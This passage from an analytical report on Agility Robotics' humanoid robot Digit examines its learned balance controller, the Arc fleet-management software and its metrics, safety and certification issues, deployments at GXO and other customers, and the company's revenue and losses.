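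Their results suggest that a small network can handle most movements. They also trained a version with 1.2 million parameters, close to the size of Agility's. In simulation, it completed 98.0% of unfamiliar movements and had an average position error of 27.7 mm, compared with 99.6% and 23.8 mm for the largest version. The largest version was only modestly more accurate, but it failed a fifth as often, which is a good reason to use a larger network in a robot that repeats a movement all day.

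The amount of computing used to train a controller is a poor guide to its quality. In October 2026, *SuperMimic* passed SONIC's overall score after three hours of training on a single GPU.

SONIC is much broader than Agility's controller. The same network can make a robot walk, crawl, box and dance, and it accepts movements from a headset, a video, a written prompt or music. It also lets other models control the feet. With a VLA directing it, the G1 opened a trash can by stepping on its pedal in seven of ten attempts. Agility's controller places the feet itself, so a VLA couldn't use it to step on a pedal.

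However, SONIC's training data support Agility's complaint about recorded motion. Fewer than 5% of the clips are categorized as object handling, and about 3% more show tool use. Luo and colleagues also count a movement as successful if the robot's body, hands and feet stay near the right height, even if the robot drifts across the room. Agility needs Digit to return to an exact spot with a heavy tote, which SONIC's main tests don't cover.

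"Foundation" fairly describes the controller's role, since Agility can build other skills on top of it and direct it with different software, such as Gemini, but the word overstates the controller's breadth. Agility ends its article by calling the controller "the first step towards" a motion foundation model, which seems about right.

### How well the controller works

Luo and colleagues report that a real G1 completed 123 of 124 movements, attempting each once. Its upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation, but the average error at its feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. Both Nvidia and Agility found the feet the hardest part to simulate.

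Agility's articles about its controller contain no comparable figures. They don't state how often Digit falls, how far its hands stray from their targets, or the weight of the "very heavy objects" they show it picking up. The 2024 article includes a chart comparing step recovery under model-based and learned control, and Velagapudi says it shows "how big of a difference" training can make. The text doesn't give success rates, the number of trials or the strength of the pushes. Robotics and Automation News (2025) also reports better step recovery, from models trained on "billions of instances," but that figure measures the amount of training, not how well Digit recovers.

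The closest published test is of the research controller from *No More Marching*, which succeeded in every simulated trial but in only about 90% of 72 trials on a real Digit V3. Most of the failures were falls, usually when the robot had to walk farther and turn sharply. Dugar and colleagues left the failed trials out of their comparison of real and simulated performance, so the two look closer than they otherwise would. Agility's product controller may be much better, but these results are a good reason not to assume that success in simulation carries over to the real robot.

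Velagapudi told Tech Briefs in July 2026 that people in logistics and manufacturing often regard even a 99% success rate as a failure. At 1,000 totes a shift, a 1% error rate means ten interventions. Agility tracks how often people have to intervene and how Digit recovers from broken totes and slippery floors, but Velagapudi gave no numbers. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites by June. If they came with a count of falls, those hours would be better evidence of how well Digit stays upright than any demonstration.

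Knowing which controller was running would also help. Nvidia says in a 2026 case study that Agility has deployed the learned controller in warehouses and factories with "improved reliability." This is the clearest statement so far that customers' robots use it, but Nvidia sells the tools that trained the controller and doesn't quantify the improvement. Nvidia also describes Digit working alongside people at GXO, whereas Velagapudi said five months later that Digit still worked in guarded cells.

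### An "always on" safety layer

Agility describes the controller as an "always on" safety layer, which presumably means it keeps running whichever skill or planner is active. If an LLM commands a reach that would tip Digit over, the controller can make the robot step or let its hand miss the target. This is an advantage over a system in which each skill handles its own balance, because engineers can add a skill without building balance into it.

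The controller cannot guarantee that Digit will stay upright. It is a neural network that has learned to keep its balance in the situations it was trained on, and engineers cannot determine its limits by inspecting its parameters. Those limits can be irregular. The first Oregon State controller survived hard pulls but fell under weaker ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that SONIC may lose balance in very fast movements or extreme conditions, and that their work does not formally address safety.

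Staying upright is also only part of safety, because a step that saves Digit from falling could land on someone's foot. Protecting people therefore takes more than the balance controller, and Digit has a separate safety controller that can bring it to a controlled stop. Shelton told the Senate that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data." For the balance controller, that data would have to include how often it fails, under what loads and on what floors.

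## Managing robots at work through Agility Arc

### Setting up a site

At a customer's site, Digit needs information on where to go, when a tote is ready and where to put it down. Much of this comes through Arc, the cloud software that Agility launched on 11 March 2024 at MODEX, a logistics trade show in Atlanta. Three months later GXO signed a multi-year robots-as-a-service (RaaS) agreement covering Digit and Arc at Flowery Branch. This means GXO pays a regular fee and Agility still owns the robots.

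Agility Robotics (2024) lists Arc's functions in its launch announcement. A customer would meet them roughly in this order:

1. **Mapping.** Staff map the area where Digit will work. At Flowery Branch, the map would need to include the places where mobile robots stop and the start of the conveyor.
2. **Defining the workflow.** They set out the job, such as taking each tote off a mobile robot and putting it on the conveyor.
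3. **Connecting other software.** Arc exchanges data with the programs that already run the building. A warehouse management system tracks stock and orders, a warehouse execution system decides which work happens next, and a manufacturing execution system tracks production in a factory.
4. **Assigning work.** When a mobile robot arrives with a tote, Arc coordinates the handoff to Digit and then to the conveyor.
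5. **Monitoring.** A dashboard displays each robot's status and performance.
6. **Support.** Staff see alerts, look for the cause of a problem and contact Agility from the same place.

The handoff is probably the hardest of these to get right. If the mobile robot drives off early, Digit reaches for a moving tote, and if the conveyor is full, Digit has to hold the tote until there is room. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, thinks Arc could become a separate product that coordinates vehicles, conveyors and other makers' robots. Arc's use so far has been an easy test, because the customer sites with published counts have only a few Digits each.

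### What Arc measures

Arc's first version reported uptime, throughput and mean time between incidents (MTBI). Uptime is the share of scheduled time when the robots can work. Throughput is the amount of work they finish in a given time, such as totes per hour. MTBI is the average operating time between problems.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three robots work an eight-hour shift, which makes 24 robot-hours, and have four incidents:

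MTBI = (3 × 8) / 4 = 6 robot-hours per incident

Suppose they also move 720 totes, and the incidents stop a robot for 1.2 hours in total. Throughput is then 30 totes per robot-hour and uptime is 95%.

A customer needs all three numbers. MTBI would be six hours whether each incident took ten seconds or an hour to clear. MTBI depends on what counts as an incident, which Agility's announcement doesn't define. Companies might differ, for example, on whether to count a bad grip that the robot recovers from without help.

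The same MTBI is also harder to manage at a larger site. At six robot-hours per incident, a site with three robots has an incident every two hours. With 50 robots, the site size Agility's management used as an example for investors, somebody would have to deal with an incident about every seven minutes.

### New skills and the data behind them

A workflow in Arc can only use skills that Digit already has. Agility's engineers train new skills on recordings of Digit being teleoperated, some of them made at customers' sites. Recording there is harder than at Agility's building, but the recordings then include the customer's totes, shelves and lighting.

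Agility's engineers use data from robots at work to decide what to do next. Hurst told MoveTheNeedle.news that collecting this data across the fleet is a way to get to more varied jobs, including picking single items and assembling kits (sets of parts packed together for one job). The data should help most with the job Digit already does. If Digit keeps dropping totes with a cracked rim, engineers would see that in the records and could demonstrate a better grip. But thousands of hours of lifting totes include very few examples of taking one bolt out of a bin, so Agility will mostly need new demonstrations for kits.

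Sacra describes Arc as already delivering skill updates over the air, but Agility writes in its 2026 primer that it is "building towards a future" in which robots can receive new skills this way. The company is the better authority on its own product, so over-the-air skill delivery is best treated as a plan. The confusion may come from the 2024 launch, when Agility promised continuous software releases for Arc. Updating a dashboard on Agility's servers is much easier and less risky than changing how a robot moves in a customer's warehouse, where a faulty skill could make it drop a 35 lb tote.

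### Why Arc doesn't handle safety

Hurst says safety decisions stay on the robot. Arc coordinates the fleet, and an independent safety system can intervene without a cloud connection. This division is sensible because Digit may run out of jobs if the network fails, but it still has to react when somebody steps in front of it.

With Digit 4, the main protection is the workcell, a guarded area that keeps people away from the robot. A workcell takes up floor space and rules out jobs in aisles that people use. It has also lost Agility business. In 2023 Amazon tested two Digits on empty totes at a warehouse south of Seattle. According to *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, an article from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, the robots could do the job but only in an area closed to employees. Hurst recalls that when the two companies discussed using more of them, Amazon said it had spent three or four years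 getting one of its own wheeled robots certified as safe, and asked how a robot that has to balance would ever be certified.

Stopping doesn't make a balancing robot safe. Digit's motors have to stay on during an emergency stop, and the robot is still balancing after it halts, so it could fall if a motor fails or somebody bumps into it. A controlled stop also relies on the balance software and the motors, so it is least dependable when one of those caused the emergency.

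Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and wants it to work near people with fewer barriers. The robot is designed to detect people and warn them with lights and sounds, and it has an independent safety controller. Depending on the situation, it is meant to go around a person, stop, or sit down. A seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall, but sitting takes time and floor space, and Agility has not given figures for either.

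A fall would matter more with the new Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg (284 lb), about twice as much as Digit 4. Agility designed it to lift 50 lb. The company plans to use Nvidia's IGX Thor computer and Halos safety technology in the robot, and FORT Robotics, a machine safety company, is helping with the safety systems. Agility is still working toward this goal, which it calls "cooperative safety".

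Agility and Boston Dynamics have also been working on common rules. ISO 25785-1 is a planned international standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still a working draft in 2025, and Shelton's Senate testimony in March 2026 describes the industry as still developing its standards. Until the standard is finished, customers have no agreed test for whether a robot like Digit 5 may work without a fence, and have to judge each maker's safety case separately. Digit did pass what Agility Robotics' *The Latest From Agility* calls an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Field Inspection" at an online retailer's warehouse in November 2025. OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator. The inspection is useful evidence about that installation, but it doesn't show whether people can safely share an aisle with the robot.

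Velagapudi thinks AI alone does not solve safety. A learned vision system may recognize people nearly every time, but its failures are hard to predict, and one could injure somebody. A separate controller with a narrow job is easier to test. Shelton told the Senate that safety "often lags behind technical ability," as it had with self-driving vehicles. Shelton argued for gaining experience first in controlled environments, the kind of setting for which Agility sells its robots.

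### Remote takeover and Arc's own security

Shelton also warned the senators about security. Researchers had found that a critical flaw in a Chinese humanoid let an outsider take control of it remotely, and that the robot continuously sent operating data to a remote server. Shelton didn't name the robot but said it sold in the United States for less than $20,000. As co-founder and chairman of a competitor, Shelton had a commercial reason to raise this, but the danger is real for any networked robot.

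Digit has one too. Arc sends work to robots and collects data about them, and Agility also wants to send new skills over the network. In its launch announcement, Agility promised "unmatched security and scalability" but gave no details. The company does not appear to have published anything since about how Digit checks that a command is genuine, who can see the camera images, how long Agility keeps them, or whether an outside firm has tested the security by trying to break in. Agility may share this information with customers privately. There is too little public evidence to rank Arc's security against that of other systems, including the Chinese robot's.

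The onboard safety controller should limit the damage from an attack. If it works as Hurst describes, an intruder in Arc could send Digit to the wrong conveyor or halt the whole site, but couldn't switch off the robot's ability to stop for a person. This protection depends on how independent the controller is. If Agility can update the controller's software over the same network, an attacker might be able to reach it.

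### What the robots have done

Agility announced on 20 November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch. The site had opened about 510 days earlier, in mid-2024, and 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates an average of 196 totes a day. The article estimates that a practiced worker moves dozens of totes an hour, so the site's average daily output is about what one person does in a shift.

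The average includes weekends and the slow early months, and Digit can't move totes faster than the mobile robots bring them. The current pace may be much faster, but outsiders can't calculate it because GXO was still using the figure of 100,000 in October 2026, eleven months after Agility announced it.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's October slides list three robots at GXO, and that the company puts accuracy there at about 98% "while on-task." At 196 totes a day, a 2% error rate would mean about four failures a day if each tote counts as one task, which is manageable with three robots. But Velagapudi has said that customers often see even 99% as a failure, and by that standard the site's accuracy is still too low.

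Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all sites, equal to seven or eight robots running around the clock for a year. The total doesn't separate paid work from trials. The number of working sites is also unclear. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, describes Digit as deployed at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies counts nine "committed" facilities, and 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) explains that the nine include places where Digit will start work soon, so it is safer to assume that fewer than nine are working. Agility hopes to have up to 25 sites by the end of 2027.

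Nexithon Technologies and MoveTheNeedle.news give these details for individual customers:

| Customer | Number of Digits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GXO, Flowery Branch | 3 | Commercial agreement since June 2024 |
| GXO, Statesville (North Carolina) and Lebanon (Tennessee) | Not published | Due in early 2027, first with Digit 4 |
| Schaeffler, US plants | 3 by Schaeffler's count, 8 by Agility's | Working |
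| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | 7 under contract, 3 being installed in April 2026 | Commercial agreement after a pilot |
| Mercado Libre, San Antonio | Not published | Commercial agreement signed |
| AGCO | Not published | Pilot expected in 2027 |

Three more manufacturers, which Agility has not named, are paying it to develop applications for them.

GXO's two new sites are the best sign in the table, because GXO has used Digit longer than any other customer and wants more. But FreightWaves reports that GXO still considers itself in the testing phase. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told analysts in August 2026 that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots, and according to 钛媒体, GXO counted no humanoids in full production in 2026. Kelleher has also said that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Agility therefore uses "commercial"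 to mean that a customer pays for the robots, even if the customer has not yet earned a return on them.

Besides its agreement with Agility, GXO has a similar one with Reflex Robotics, and in November it signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 humanoids over four years.

Agility could resolve most of the doubt about performance by publishing data it should already have. Nexithon Technologies lists four figures that no company publishes: how many totes a robot moves in an hour, how long each robot works, its uptime, and how often a person has to help. Arc has reported uptime and throughput since its first version, and MTBI would largely cover the last figure. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief technology officer, said at the launch that Arc would bring "unprecedented levels of transparency," but so far only customers have that transparency.

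### What customers have paid

Agility's revenue is very small for a company with its operating record. Press and investor reports on its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission put revenue at about $310,000 in 2024, $1.78 million in 2025, and $174,362 in the first half of 2026, down from about $625,000 in the first half of 2025. 钛媒体 attributes most of the drop to a one-off robot sale of about $500,000 in early 2025.

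In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's close reading of the filing, Sankar (2026) calculates that 87% of the 2025 revenue came from robots sold outright. Services revenue, which includes payments for robots at work as well as training and software support, was only $213,349. Nearly two-thirds of the year's revenue came from related parties, meaning businesses with another tie to Agility. One of them, an investor, accounted for just over $1 million through an order for five robots. Sales to independent customers were about $650,000.

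Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for a Digit 5, plus about $25,000 for installation. At those prices, its entire revenue from the first half of 2026 would equal the fees for three or four robots. The number of robots at work can't be worked out from revenue, because Digit 4 may cost customers less and some may have had free or discounted trials. But very little of the robots' work so far has earned the fees that Agility's plans depend on.

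Digit is worth its price to a customer only if it works long hours. Sankar estimates that it costs the same as a warehouse worker if it works about 330 hours a month, or two shifts, and about twice as much if it works only one. The estimate compares cost per hour, so a robot that is slower than a person compares less well on cost per tote. If three robots had worked at Flowery Branch for the whole 17 months at Digit 5's price, each of the 100,000 totes would have cost about $4.30 to move. At $30.50 an hour, the figure Agility uses, a person who moves 30 totes an hour costs about $1 a tote. Digit 5's fast charging should lower the hourly cost, but only at sites with enough work to fill the more than 20 hours a day that Agility is aiming for.

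Agility also lost $138 million in 2025, and before the merger its management warned that the company didn't have enough cash for another year. Operations used $86.2 million in cash in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the $465 million from the listing would last roughly two and a half years.

The biggest reason for optimism in the accounts is an order worth more than $300 million, but it has many conditions. It is a three-year RaaS contract for 1,000 Digit 5 robots with one unnamed customer, which is a related party. Agility has to meet agreed milestones and specifications. The customer also receives 453 warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) for each robot that goes into service, or 453,000 in all. Sankar points out that Agility deducts the value of such warrants from revenue under its accounting rules, so it will record less than the contract price.

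The order for 1,000 robots at $300 million over three years comes to $100,000 per robot per year. That is almost exactly the planned price, so the order is at least consistent with Agility's other figures. Filling it is as much a manufacturing problem as a software one, and Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November 2026. Sankar says the parts for each robot cost about $150,000, which comes to $150 million for the whole order. Under RaaS, Agility has to pay for those parts before the fees come in.
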